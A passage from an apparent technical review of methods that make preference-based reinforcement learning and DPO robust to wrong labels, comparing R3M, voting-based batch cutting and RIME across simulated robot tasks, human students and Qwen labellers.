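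For the same reason, R3M cannot protect against wrong labels that outnumber the correct ones on some kind of comparison. When wrong labels are a minority, the cap makes the majority count for more. If 30% of a teacher's labels on many similar pairs are wrong, and the reward model has to treat those pairs alike, ordinary training settles on a probability of 70% for the better behaviour, while R3M with λ = 0.3 settles on 87%. A network flexible enough to memorise each label can still do so under R3M, but it takes longer because each wrong label has less influence.

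Bukharin and colleagues prove that the error in the learned reward, measured as a squared distance, is at most proportional to

$$\frac{4s}{n} + \frac{C\,|S||A|}{n}$$

where n is the number of comparisons, s the number of corrupted labels, C a constant, and |S||A| the number of combinations of state and action. The second term is the usual error from having limited data. The first also disappears as n grows, but only if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. At a steady error rate of 10% or 30%, s/n stays at 0.1 or 0.3 however many labels the program collects, so the theorem does not guarantee that R3M will find the true reward.

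Another weakness of the theorem is its penalty of 1/n, which amounts to λ = 1 for each label because the loss is averaged over all n comparisons. A label's pull is always below 1, so by the printed formulas every correction δ would be zero and R3M would be identical to ordinary training. The bound is therefore better evidence that a few wrong labels do limited damage than that R3M reduces the damage.

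Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper) with three kinds of faulty teacher: stochastic, myopic and what they call irrational. The first two are much like those in B-Pref. R3M did better than ordinary reward learning in every combination of robot and teacher. But ordinary reward learning has no defence against wrong labels, so these results do not show whether limiting a label's influence works better than discarding the label.

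The same correction can be added to DPO, where the score gap comes from the language model. Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on dialogue and summarisation, with Claude 3 as the judge. R3M did better than ordinary DPO on both tasks, both with the original labels and with some reversed at random. They take the gain on the original labels as a sign that a small share of those labels was already wrong. That is plausible, but limiting each label's influence could also help by reducing overfitting to correct labels.

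### Giving every label one vote

R3M limits how much a label can influence a single reward function. Hypothesis space batch cutting, by Xie and colleagues, starts with many candidate reward functions and uses each batch of comparisons to rule some of them out. A candidate gets one vote for each label it agrees with and loses one vote for each disagreement, whether it ranks the two segments almost equally or puts the one the label didn't prefer far ahead.

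Xie and colleagues allow for a set share of wrong labels when deciding which candidate rewards to keep. With ten comparisons in a batch and an allowance of 20%, a candidate must agree with at least eight labels. Requiring agreement with all ten would be safe only if every label were correct, because a single wrong label would rule out the true reward. That mistake would be permanent, since later batches can only shrink the set of candidates.

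Xie and colleagues emphasise that the program never has to identify the wrong labels. One candidate may survive despite disagreeing with the third and seventh labels, and another despite disagreeing with the first and second. The program can use later batches to choose between them. RIME, by contrast, uses a single averaged prediction to choose which labels to discard. The allowance for disagreement also lets candidates survive when they disagree with two correct labels, so each batch rules out fewer candidates and the program may need more comparisons.

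A reward network has too many weights for the program to map out every surviving candidate, so it keeps 16 networks and adjusts them to satisfy a smooth version of the voting rule. It then replaces those that fail the exact rule with slightly altered copies of the survivors. The robot chooses its actions by simulating many possible sequences and comparing their average reward under these networks, so the method, unlike PEBBLE, does not train a policy by reinforcement learning.

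Xie and colleagues compared their method ("Voting" in the table) with the PEBBLE-style baseline on three standard control tasks, with five runs each. The second column gives the result of planning with the true reward.

| Task | True reward | Baseline, no errors | Voting, no errors | Baseline, 20% errors | Voting, 20% errors | Baseline, 30% errors | Voting, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
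| Cartpole | 149 | 143 | 138 | 52 | 131 | 43 | 111 |
| Walker | 473 | 444 | 459 | 402 | 447 | 277 | 417 |
| Humanoid | 210 | 107 | 135 | 84 | 118 | 69 | 107 |

Voting's advantage with 30% errors is large on Cartpole and Walker, even allowing for the spread between runs (277 ± 62 against 417 ± 12 on Walker). It is less certain on Humanoid, where voting also had the higher average without errors. With 20% errors, voting did better on average on two tasks with a robotic hand and one where a four-legged robot stands up on its back legs.

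Some of the advantage may have come from the larger number of networks, since the baseline had only three. Xie and colleagues also set the allowance to the true error rate, which would be unknown outside a simulation. Knowing the exact rate may not matter much, because on Walker with 20% errors, an allowance of 30% worked about as well as the correct one, though an allowance of zero did much worse.

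A more serious difficulty is how the errors are spread across batches. Xie and colleagues prove that the true reward is not ruled out if no batch contains more wrong labels than the allowance. Their simulated teacher reverses randomly selected labels within each batch, apparently a fixed share, so the batches would meet this condition by design. If each label instead had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, about 32% of ten-label batches would contain three or more wrong labels. The Walker experiment used 120 batches at that error rate, so about 39 would break the condition, and any one of those could rule out the true reward.

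The share of wrong labels varies less from batch to batch when batches are larger, but the allowance must still be somewhat above the average error rate. With 100 labels per batch and an allowance of 30%, fewer than 1% of batches would exceed it. This calculation assumes that errors are independent. A batch full of comparisons that the teacher finds confusing, or one labelled entirely by a careless annotator, could contain far more errors than the allowance.

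## How much filtering and flipping gain against random errors

RIME combines the warm start, discarding and flipping. Its main tests used the mistake teacher, which reverses labels at random. Cheng and colleagues chose this teacher because it had been especially harmful in earlier work. They reasoned that a defence built for a hard case should adapt to easier ones.

### Six tasks and five error rates

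The main experiment used three locomotion tasks (Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped) and three manipulation tasks (Button Press, Sweep Into and Hammer). In Cheetah, a two-legged robot must run, and in Sweep Into, a robotic arm must sweep a ball into a hole. The error rates were 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, and each method had ten runs at each rate.

At error rates of 20% and above, every task had twice as many labels (Walker went from 500 to 1,000, for example), except that Hammer had four times as many, 80,000, at 30%. All the methods got the same number of labels, so the comparison between them is fair, but the extra labels make averages over the five rates hide much of the damage from errors. The table gives these averages with their standard deviations, as returns for the first three tasks and success percentages for the others.

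| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | MRN | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 692 ± 193 | 211 ± 195 | 584 ± 272 | 537 ± 281 | 838 ± 133 |
| Cheetah | 605 ± 127 | 341 ± 178 | 424 ± 205 | 539 ± 170 | 602 ± 96 |
| Quadruped | 209 ± 107 | 126 ± 40 | 153 ± 131 | 140 ± 88 | 416 ± 181 |
| Button Press | 50 ± 30 | 43 ± 28 | 27 ± 19 | 43 ± 31 | 86 ± 23 |
| Sweep Into | 19 ± 30 | 16 ± 23 | 15 ± 19 | 15 ± 23 | 52 ± 43 |
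| Hammer | 26 ± 32 | 11 ± 23 | 12 ± 19 | 6 ± 10 | 42 ± 42 |

SURF, RUNE and MRN all try to learn more from each label. RUNE uses the reward model's uncertainty to encourage exploration, and MRN adjusts the reward model according to how well the value network performs. With noisy labels, all three did worse than plain PEBBLE on every task. Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods designed to need fewer labels depend too heavily on those labels being right. PEBBLE is therefore the only strong baseline in the table.

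Compared with PEBBLE, RIME doubled the return on Quadruped and raised success on Button Press from 50% to 86%. On Cheetah its return was about the same as PEBBLE's (602 against 605), though its runs varied less. Cheng and colleagues do not explain the exception. One difference is that RIME explored for only 2,000 steps on Cheetah, compared with 9,000 on the other tasks, so the warm start had less to learn from.

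Success rates on Sweep Into and Hammer vary across runs nearly as much as they could. RIME averaged 52% on Sweep Into. With that average, the standard deviation cannot exceed 50 points, and it reaches 50 only if every run either always succeeds or always fails. RIME's was 43, so most of its agents must have either nearly mastered the task or barely learned it. The 52% is therefore closer to the share of runs that worked than to the success rate of a typical agent. With 50 runs per average, RIME's lead over PEBBLE is more than four standard errors on Sweep Into but only about two on Hammer.

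### Simpler ways to ignore suspicious labels

PEBBLE has no defence against wrong labels, so beating it doesn't show that RIME's particular defence is a good one. Cheng and colleagues therefore added four general-purpose methods to PEBBLE and tested them with 30% of labels wrong. Label smoothing did not help. The other three reduce or remove the influence of labels that the predictor contradicts.

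Adaptive denoising training (ADT), which comes from research on recommender systems, drops the comparisons with the highest loss. The share it drops rises steadily from zero to 30%. That maximum equals the true error rate, so ADT uses information that RIME's threshold does not.

The other two methods change the loss. If the predictor gives a label probability p, the ordinary loss is an infinite sum:

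$$-\ln p = (1-p) + \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} + \frac{(1-p)^3}{3} + \dots$$

Mean absolute error (MAE) keeps only the first term, and t-CE, a truncated form of cross-entropy, keeps the first four. With t terms, a label's pull on the score gap is

$$(1-p)\left[\,1-(1-p)^t\,\right]$$

In the running example, with a score gap of 2.0, the wrong label's pull falls from 0.88 to 0.35 under t-CE and to 0.10 under MAE, which is no stronger than the correct label's pull. When the score gap against a label is 5, its pull is 0.03 under t-CE and 0.007 under MAE. Both losses therefore nearly discard such labels without using a threshold.

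| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 ± 157 | 125 ± 38 | 22.0 ± 13.8 | 8.6 ± 4.8 |
| With MAE | 453 ± 295 | 246 ± 22 | 71.2 ± 31.0 | 17.8 ± 26.9 |
| With t-CE | 548 ± 240 | 234 ± 47 | 36.0 ± 35.2 | 20.2 ± 31.4 |
| With ADT | 572 ± 247 | 295 ± 194 | 74.1 ± 20.9 | 37.6 ± 26.1 |
| RIME | 741 ± 139 | 301 ± 184 | 80.0 ± 27.7 | 58.5 ± 42.0 |

(PEBBLE's 125 on Quadruped seems to come from runs with 2,000 labels. With 4,000, the number RIME had, it scored 165.)

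ADT had the best average of the three on every task. On Quadruped and Button Press, its average was too close to RIME's for the difference to be meaningful. RIME's leads on Walker and Hammer are larger, but if each figure averages five runs, as in RIME's other side experiments, neither lead is much more than one standard error.

Most of RIME's lead over ADT on Walker and Button Press could come from its warm start, though Cheng and colleagues credit its moving threshold, which tolerates unfamiliar behaviour. They added ADT to PEBBLE, so it had no warm start. When they removed the warm start from RIME in an ablation, its averages fell to 457 on Walker and 65 on Button Press, both below ADT's. The runs vary too much to show that ADT is the better filter. A run of ADT with a warm start would have tested whether the warm start explains RIME's lead.

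### Errors against the number of labels

Cheng and colleagues raised the error rate while holding the number of labels constant to isolate the effect of the errors. They then gave some tasks more labels. Each cell in this table gives RIME's result, with PEBBLE's in brackets.

| Task | Labels | 10% errors | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | 909 (749) | 806 (490) | 493 (230) |
| Walker | 1,000 | – | 894 (656) | 741 (431) |
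| Quadruped | 2,000 | 484 (292) | 400 (171) | 117 (125) |
| Quadruped | 4,000 | – | 477 (212) | 301 (165) |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 100 (93) | 92 (22) | 39 (18) |
| Button Press | 20,000 | – | 93 (26) | 80 (22) |
| Hammer | 20,000 | 47 (37) | 41 (20) | 2 (16) |
| Hammer | 80,000 | – | – | 59 (9) |

With the smaller number of labels, RIME's advantage over PEBBLE was largest at 20% errors on all four tasks. It was 70 points on Button Press. At 10%, the errors did less damage, so there was less to repair. At 30%, the advantage shrank, and RIME did no better than PEBBLE on Quadruped and Hammer.

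A likely reason is that the filter needs a fairly good predictor, and training on a few labels with many errors produces a poor one. In the earlier calculation, at a 30% error rate, a predictor that ranks 60% of pairs correctly discards 28 correct labels for every 18 wrong ones, which leaves the reward model with even less data to learn from.

Extra labels helped RIME most on tasks where it had been failing. With 30% of labels wrong, doubling the number of labels raised its success rate on Button Press from 39% to 80% and its score on Quadruped from 117 to 301. PEBBLE gained only four percentage points on Button Press from the same increase, and its success rate on Hammer was no higher with four times the labels. On Walker, however, PEBBLE gained about as much as RIME.

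RIME also saves labels. It did better than PEBBLE with twice as many labels in five of the six cases where that comparison is available. The exception was Quadruped with 30% errors. But Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that RIME needs more labels as the error rate rises, and they name this trade-off as its main limitation.

### Error rates above 30%

At some point, adding labels no longer makes up for the errors in them. Cheng and colleagues looked for that point by raising the error rate on Walker and Cheetah and supplying up to ten times as many labels. They report average returns over five runs, but not the spread across runs.

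| Task | Labels | 35% errors | 40% | 45% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 1,000 | 647 | 498 | 164 | – |
| Walker | 5,000 | – | 501 | 211 | 145 |
| Walker | 10,000 | – | 555 | 313 | 217 |
| Cheetah | 1,000 | 404 | 247 | – | – |
| Cheetah | 5,000 | 440 | 347 | – | – |
| Cheetah | 10,000 | 504 | 393 | – | – |

They conclude that RIME fails at a 45% error rate on Walker and at 40% on Cheetah, even with 10,000 labels, but they do not define failure. The last column provides a baseline for Walker, where an agent trained on 10,000 labels with a 50% error rate, equivalent to coin flips, scored 217. The score of 313 at 45% therefore reflects very little learning. Cheetah has no such baseline, and its return rose from 247 to 393 as the number of labels increased, so its results need not count as failure.

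Some of the decline is unavoidable. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a bound for language models trained on comparisons with random errors. For a simplified class of models, and with a loss corrected for a known error rate, the gap between the trained model and the best one is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where n is the number of comparisons and d the number of parameters. Keeping this bound constant takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, the same factor as in the earlier rough calculation. It is 6.25 at an error rate of 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

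RIME did worse than this factor predicts. By this factor, 10,000 labels with a 40% error rate are worth 400 clean ones, and 1,000 labels with a 30% error rate are worth 160. Yet RIME scored 555 on Walker with the first set and 741 with the second, so a shortage of information cannot be the whole explanation.

Early mistakes probably matter too. In the crouching walker example, the filter turned a wrong majority among the first five labels into a lasting error. The chance that most of five labels are wrong is 16% at an error rate of 30%, 32% at 40% and 41% at 45%. More errors of this kind would help explain why, at an error rate of 40%, ten times as many labels raised Walker's return by only 11%.

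### Teachers that do not err at random

A defence against label errors may also do harm when there are no errors. An oracle teacher gives only correct labels, so every discard or flip is a mistake. Cheng and colleagues ran RIME and PEBBLE five times with this teacher and with three others from B-Pref. PEBBLE's results are again in brackets.

| Task | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
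| Walker | 959 (877) | 955 (931) | 951 (904) | 952 (763) |
| Quadruped | 678 (620) | 784 (743) | 756 (776) | 688 (623) |
| Button Press | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
| Hammer | 56 (37) | 54 (53) | 55 (55) | 71 (48) |

These results show no sign that filtering hurt RIME. Its average fell below PEBBLE's only with the skip teacher, on Quadruped and (by less than a point) on Hammer, and both differences are tiny compared with the spread across runs. The filter may still have done some harm, because RIME also had its warm start, which could have made up for some lost labels. MRN did better than RIME with the oracle on Hammer (67% against 56%), but the runs there varied by 27 to 40 points.

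The equal teacher declares a tie when the two totals differ by less than a tenth of what the current agent earns, on average, over a segment. RIME's formulas happen to treat such ties gently. A tie is a label of 0.5, and its divergence is

$$D = -\tfrac12 \ln\left[\,4p(1-p)\,\right]$$

where p is the predicted probability that the first segment is better. At the threshold where RIME settled on Walker, it keeps a tie unless the predictor is more than 96% sure that one segment is better. Flipping a tie also does nothing, because reversing 0.5 gives 0.5.

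RIME's clearest gain came with the myopic teacher on Walker, where PEBBLE averaged 763 ± 166 and RIME 952 ± 2. The myopic teacher gives most weight to the end of a segment, so its errors follow a pattern. But a walker with a steady gait moves much the same way at the start and end of a short clip, so this teacher may seldom have been wrong. Cheng and colleagues do not report how often it contradicted the oracle. The result is therefore weak evidence about patterned errors in general. Li and colleagues later found that PbRL methods without a defence often did better than RIME when errors followed a pattern.

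### Five students and a backflip

Cheng and colleagues also tried RIME with people. Five students from unrelated fields, who knew nothing about robotics, taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips. The students got no guidance beyond being told the goal.

Each student gave 100 labels to an agent trained with RIME and 100 to an agent trained with PEBBLE, in sessions of ten. The program shuffled the two agents' clips together, so the students did not know which agent they were judging. It kept each student's labels separate, which gives five matched pairs of runs. Labelling took about five minutes in all, or at most three seconds per comparison.

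Nearly 40% of the students' labels contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the backflip. Even so, RIME did much better than PEBBLE and produced an agent that could do several backflips in a row.

The students' disagreements were almost certainly not random errors, because this result is hard to reconcile with the simulations. At an error rate of 40%, RIME struggled on Cheetah with 10,000 labels, but here it succeeded with 100. By the factor above, 100 labels with 40% random errors are equivalent to four clean ones, which are too few to teach a backflip.

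Some of them may not have been errors at all. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) prints a backflip reward for Hopper, probably the one that Cheng and colleagues used:

$$r = \text{backroll} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{effort} + 0.05\,\text{backslide})$$

Here "effort" is the product of the motor commands and the joint speeds. The formula mainly rewards backward rotation and has no term for landing upright, so a student who preferred a clean hop to a tumble would often contradict it. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing the formula, and they describe the resulting backflip as "a lot less elegant" than one taught with about 900 human comparisons.

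Other disagreements were probably on pairs that hardly mattered. The mistake teacher corrupts easy comparisons as often as close ones, and *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that this produces labels no reward function can explain. The students' labels may not have had this problem. If 80 of a student's 100 pairs showed nothing like a backflip, and the student agreed with the formula on half of those, there would be 40 disagreements even if the student judged the other 20 pairs perfectly.

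In the PEBBLE experiments, Lee and colleagues gave the feedback themselves and taught Hopper a backflip with 50 comparisons, without any method for handling label noise. The task therefore needs few labels when the teacher knows what to look for, and twenty good comparisons might be nearly enough. A simulated test with thousands of randomly corrupted labels is a poor guide to this task.

Better instructions might also have reduced the disagreement. For each task, *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting human feedback, shows annotators five comparisons that an expert has labelled and explained. It also lets them answer that two clips are equally good. The RIME students had no worked examples.

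The test shows that RIME can learn from untrained people on at least one task. Five pairs of runs are too few to show how much RIME beats PEBBLE by in general. If the two methods were equally good, RIME would still win with all five students one time in 32.

It is also unclear which part of RIME produced the result. The warm start trains the reward model to give higher rewards to rarely visited states, and a robot is very rarely upside down in mid-air. RIME's reward model may therefore have favoured something like a backflip before the first student gave a label. In that case, the choice of task explains more of the result than discarding and flipping do.

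## Errors that depend on what is being compared

The Hopper students' disagreements probably clustered on clips that were hard to tell apart. There is better evidence that people's answers depend on what they are comparing in Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They collected labels from 2,033 people, with 50 people judging each pair of clips and the majority answer serving as the label. They began with one set of 200 clip pairs of the Walker robot and asked which clip was the better example of standing, of walking and of running. After they removed 27 pairs that people could not judge, the majority matched the benchmark reward on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. (Not every mismatch is a mistake. People could declare a tie, which the scripted teacher never did.)

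People's labels also became less useful late in training. After the last round of labels, agents that had learned to stand from people's labels earned 61% of the return of an agent trained on the true reward, compared with 96% for scripted labels. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people guide the agent less well once its behaviour is close to the goal. Yet by then people agreed with one another more, with Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for complete agreement) rising from about 0.1 to 0.45. Independent mistakes would not make labels less useful while agreement rose, so at least some of the disagreement with the reward followed a pattern.

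### Four ways to build a pattern

Li and colleagues tested what such patterns do to RIME, using several versions of the reversal probability N(A, B).

**Similarity.** The teacher errs more often on segments that are alike:

$$N(A,B) = \min\left(1,\; \frac{1}{\lVert A-B\rVert^2}\right)$$

Here A and B are the two segments, each written as one long list of numbers containing all its states and actions. A squared distance of 10 gives a 10% chance of error, and a squared distance of 1 or less makes an error certain. A second version compares the segments after compression. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it, reduces each segment from 1,150–4,500 numbers to 128–512.

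**Feature size.** A robot whose joints jerk violently may be hard to judge. Let Δ be the average size of some chosen features in A minus their average size in B. Then

$$N(A,B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,\ln(1+|\Delta|)\,\operatorname{sign}(\Delta)\big)$$

with β set to 1. The features are joint torques in the locomotion tasks and the displacement of the arm's end in the manipulation tasks. This formula cannot produce the intended error rates by itself. If Δ is 1, the chance of error is two thirds, but listing the same two segments in the opposite order makes it one third, so the average over both orders is always 50%. The experiments used rates of 10% to 40%, so they must have rescaled these values or used them only to rank the pairs.

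**Margin.** The teacher is wrong whenever the reward model itself can barely separate the segments:

$$N(A,B) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |R(A)-R(B)| < t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

R is the reward model's total score for a segment, and t is set so that the desired share of pairs falls below it.

**Hybrids.** These combine a small margin with one of the other patterns. Each pair gets a score

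$$\alpha f + (1-\alpha)u$$

where f is high for similar segments (or for large differences in feature size) and u is high when the margin is small. The pairs with the highest scores get wrong labels. For the similarity hybrids α was 0.5. For the feature-size hybrid, Li and colleagues tried several values for each task and error rate and kept the "optimum", which seems to mean the most harmful. Its results are therefore closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

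They also tried adversarial errors, chosen with knowledge of the correct labels to get past RIME's divergence filter.

The margin model makes more errors on close pairs than a confused person would. Someone who can't tell two clips apart has to guess, and half of the guesses are right, so an error rate of 40% would require 80% of pairs to be indistinguishable. The margin model's errors also depend on the reward model's scores, which a person never sees. Early in training, the reward model might score a fall and a stride almost equally, and the margin model would then mislabel the pair, though anyone watching would get it right. The margin results are a useful stress test, but I would not use them to predict the effects of human mistakes.

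### Why the filter misses margin errors

Even with a perfect reward model, as in the earlier example, divergence barely separates right labels from wrong ones when the two responses have similar scores. If the scores are equal, either label has a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69.

With its discarding threshold at the level where it settled on Walker, RIME keeps either label on any pair with a gap below 0.50, or 0.01 per step over a 50-step segment. The stricter threshold on Button Press lowers that gap to 0.035 but doesn't solve the problem, because the predictor's ranking of such close pairs may be little better than chance, and roughly half of the wrong labels would then agree with it and stay. Flipping does not help either, because it requires a divergence of 6.9 and the divergence on these pairs is only 0.7.

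The wrong labels that remain strongly affect training. A label on a pair that the predictor rates evenly has a pull of 0.5, about four times that of a label the predictor already gives 88%. Margin errors leave no correct labels on these pairs to oppose the wrong ones, so training moves the predictor towards the wrong ranking. The wrong labels then have low divergences, and correct labels on similar pairs start to look suspicious.

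### Results on six tasks

Li and colleagues ran RIME on the same six tasks as the original experiments, at error rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, with five runs for each setting. Walker and Cheetah had 1,000 labels, Quadruped 4,000, Button Press and Sweep Into 20,000, and Hammer 80,000. The table gives average returns at an error rate of 30%. The values for the manipulation tasks are on a larger scale because they are returns, not success rates. Figures in bold differ from the random-error result for the same task by more than two standard errors.

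| Type of error | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped | Button Press | Sweep Into | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 363 | 473 | 313 | 2,782 | 1,718 | 2,391 |
| Similarity | 517 | 381 | 214 | **1,306** | 197 | **851** |
| Similarity (compressed) | **663** | 369 | 230 | – | – | – |
| Feature size | **625** | 440 | 216 | **3,477** | **3,897** | 1,477 |
| Margin | 498 | **182** | 195 | **865** | 1,618 | **860** |
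| Similarity and margin | 369 | **295** | 156 | **1,124** | 385 | **821** |
| Similarity (compressed) and margin | 267 | 433 | 150 | – | – | – |
| Feature size and margin | 338 | 403 | 130 | – | – | – |
| Adversarial | 550 | 408 | **85** | **714** | 87 | **814** |

Margin errors did more harm than random errors on Cheetah, Button Press and Hammer, as expected from the arithmetic. On Cheetah, the return was 473 ± 83 with random errors and 182 ± 114 with margin errors, a difference of more than four standard errors. At an error rate of 40%, the return was still 309 ± 102 with random errors, but it fell to 2 with margin errors and 0.04 with the hybrid of similarity and margin. On Walker, however, margin errors did no more harm than random ones at an error rate of 30%.

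Similarity errors had no clear effect on Cheetah or Quadruped but were very harmful on Button Press and Hammer. Li and colleagues argue that similar segments usually have similar rewards, so mislabelling them does little harm. That makes sense when comparing two strides. In manipulation, however, a difference of a centimetre can decide whether the button goes down, while hardly changing the numerical distance between the two segments.

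The evidence at low error rates is mixed. Li and colleagues emphasise that at a 10% error rate, patterned errors gave a lower average than random errors in 20 of the 24 locomotion comparisons (83%), but none of the 24 differences exceeds two standard errors. The eight comparisons on each task share the same five random-error runs, so a lucky set of runs could account for much of the count. The evidence from the manipulation tasks is stronger. On Hammer, with 10% of labels wrong, the return was 4,058 with random errors and 1,378 with similarity errors.

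Feature-size errors, by contrast, did less harm than random errors at 30% on Walker (625 ± 94 against 363 ± 177), Button Press and Sweep Into. Li and colleagues suggest that these errors are easy to detect because they share a recognisable feature. Their runs of PEBBLE, which has no filter, support this. On Walker at 30%, PEBBLE scored 535 with random errors and only 209 with feature-size errors, so the feature-size errors did more harm when they were not filtered out. The filter probably catches them because they fall on pairs that differ a great deal, where a reasonably accurate predictor is confident and a wrong label has a high divergence. The advantage disappears if the errors become common enough to mislead the predictor. On Cheetah at 40%, the return was 114 with feature-size errors and 309 with random ones.

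### The missing half of RIME's return on Walker

The 363 for random errors on Walker is the rerun result mentioned earlier, about half the original 741. The next table compares the two sets of results where both used the same number of labels.

| Task | Error rate | Cheng and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 20% | 894 ± 80 | 633 ± 153 |
| Walker | 30% | 741 ± 139 | 363 ± 177 |
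| Walker | 40% | 498 | 120 ± 104 |
| Quadruped | 20% | 477 ± 152 | 328 ± 168 |
| Quadruped | 30% | 301 ± 184 | 313 ± 194 |
| Cheetah | 40% | 247 | 309 ± 102 |

The discrepancy is largely confined to Walker, where it exceeds three standard errors at error rates of both 20% and 30%. The number of labels does not explain it, since both groups used 1,000 at these error rates. The published settings do not explain it either, since both groups list 9,000 steps of pre-training, a learning rate of 0.0005 and 20,000 steps between labelling sessions. The learning rates differ only for Cheetah (0.001 in the original, 0.0005 in the rerun), where the results roughly agree.

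On Walker at 30% noise, PEBBLE scored 535 ± 281 in the rerun and 431 ± 157 in the original, so the simulator and the scripted teacher are unlikely to explain RIME's lower score in the rerun. The cause is more likely specific to RIME. In the original experiments, RIME scored 457 without its warm start and 493 with half the labels, and the rerun's 363 could differ from either by chance. The rerun may have left out the warm start or used fewer labels, but this is only a guess, because Li and colleagues state that they pre-trained the reward model and used 1,000 labels.

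The low baseline affects the contrary cases, because the original 741 is higher than every figure in the Walker column. Against 741, no pattern would look easier than random errors. A fault in the rerun would probably have lowered the other figures too, so comparisons within the column are safer than comparisons across papers. I would still put more weight on Button Press and Sweep Into as evidence that feature-size errors can be easier to handle.

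### Methods with no defence at all

Li and colleagues also tested three methods that are not designed to detect wrong labels (PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF) with random errors and seven of the patterns. They report that RIME was not consistently the best method in 94% of settings on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped.

The final averages in the paper's tables give lower figures than those reported. RIME failed to come first in 26 of 32 settings on Cheetah (81%), 16 on Walker (50%) and 9 on Quadruped (28%). Four equally good methods would each fail to come first 75% of the time, so even the reported 63% and 56% are better than chance for RIME.

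Against PEBBLE alone, RIME had the higher average in 21 of 32 settings on Walker, 28 of 32 on Quadruped and 13 of 32 on Cheetah. On the manipulation tasks, it was the best of the four methods in 45 of the 60 settings they shared, and ten of the 15 exceptions were on Hammer. According to the paper's abstract, a method with no denoising can outperform a noise-robust one in the majority of settings. This fits Cheetah, where RIME had no advantage over PEBBLE in the original experiments either, but it fits the other tasks poorly.

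On Cheetah, though, RIME's defence seems to have backfired. With the hybrid of similarity and margin at 30%, PEBBLE scored 514 ± 103 and RIME 295 ± 132. At 40%, PEBBLE scored 280 and RIME learned nothing.

SURF often did worst on the locomotion tasks. With 10% similarity errors on Walker, it scored 512, compared with PEBBLE's 893. SURF also trains on labels generated by its own reward model, which probably repeat the teacher's mistakes. If a teacher always mislabels one kind of pair, the reward model applies the wrong ranking to unlabelled pairs of the same kind, and can add up to four wrong labels for each one from the teacher.

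This explanation is plausible but incomplete. On Quadruped with 30% errors, SURF averaged higher with each of the seven patterns than with random errors, and on Button Press with 30% random errors it scored 709 to PEBBLE's 259.

### Qwen as the teacher

Because scripted error patterns are artificial, Li and colleagues also used labels from three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a family of vision-language models. The model first described two images and then chose the one closer to the goal. If the model made no clear choice, the program dropped the pair. The tasks were CartPole, where a moving cart must keep a pole upright, and Soccer, where a robotic arm must push a ball into a goal. For comparison, the researchers also trained agents on labels with the same share of random errors. Returns on CartPole are negative, and values closer to zero are better.

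| Task | Model size (parameters) | Wrong labels | Return, Qwen's labels | Return, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7 billion | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole | 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole | 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer | 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer | 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer | 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

In the first row, the small model's labels have an error rate of 45.8%. If those errors were random, the earlier formula implies that it would take about 140 such labels to equal one clean label. Yet the agent learned reasonably well from them, because most of the mistakes were on images in which the pole leaned at almost the same angle. Suppose a labeller is always right on the clearest 8% of pairs and guesses on the rest. Its overall error rate is 46%, but 1,000 of its labels include about 80 reliable ones on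 the pairs that matter most.

The other rows are less informative. The larger models had only one run each, so the apparent advantage of random errors on CartPole at 7% could be chance. No agent solved Soccer with either kind of label. Some of Qwen's mistakes on Soccer were unrelated to similarity. In one pair, the ball was already in the goal, but the model described it as out of view. That pair had a large true difference. A larger share of errors on such pairs may partly explain why a labeller is harmful, as it may have done for the Gemini labels in the TREND experiments.

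### Using the pattern against the errors

If errors follow a pattern, a program designed for that pattern can look for them directly. Li and colleagues tried this on Walker with similarity errors, reducing or removing the influence of the most similar pairs in RIME's training. When the program was given the error rate and trained only on the corresponding share of least similar pairs, it did better than plain RIME throughout. Training on only the least similar half, which doesn't require the error rate, helped when 30% or 40% of labels were wrong. This approach requires knowing what kind of mistake the teacher makes.

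Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, try to learn the pattern instead. Their method, for language models, gives each comparison x its own estimated error rate, calculated from features such as the lengths of the two answers. If p is the probability that the predictor gives to the label, the loss is

$$L = -\ln\left[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x(1-p)\right]$$

Christiano and colleagues used this correction with ε fixed at 5%. If ε varies between comparisons, the loss becomes a gradual form of discarding and flipping. A comparison with an estimated error rate of 50% has no influence, and above 50% the loss favors the opposite label. Unlike RIME's thresholds, this can reverse the label on a pair that the predictor rates as even.

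Xu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers, after reversing 30% of the labels according to features of the answers. Their method ranked 71.0% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 73.1% when they reversed none. Robust DPO, which assumes one error rate for every pair, ranked 56.9% correctly, and the other four methods scored slightly lower.

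This was a favourable test because the simulated errors came from the same kind of formula that the method fits. Real labels are harder to interpret. If annotators often choose the shorter answer, the program can treat that as a mistake linked to length or as a preference for brevity, and one label per pair may not be enough to tell which is right.

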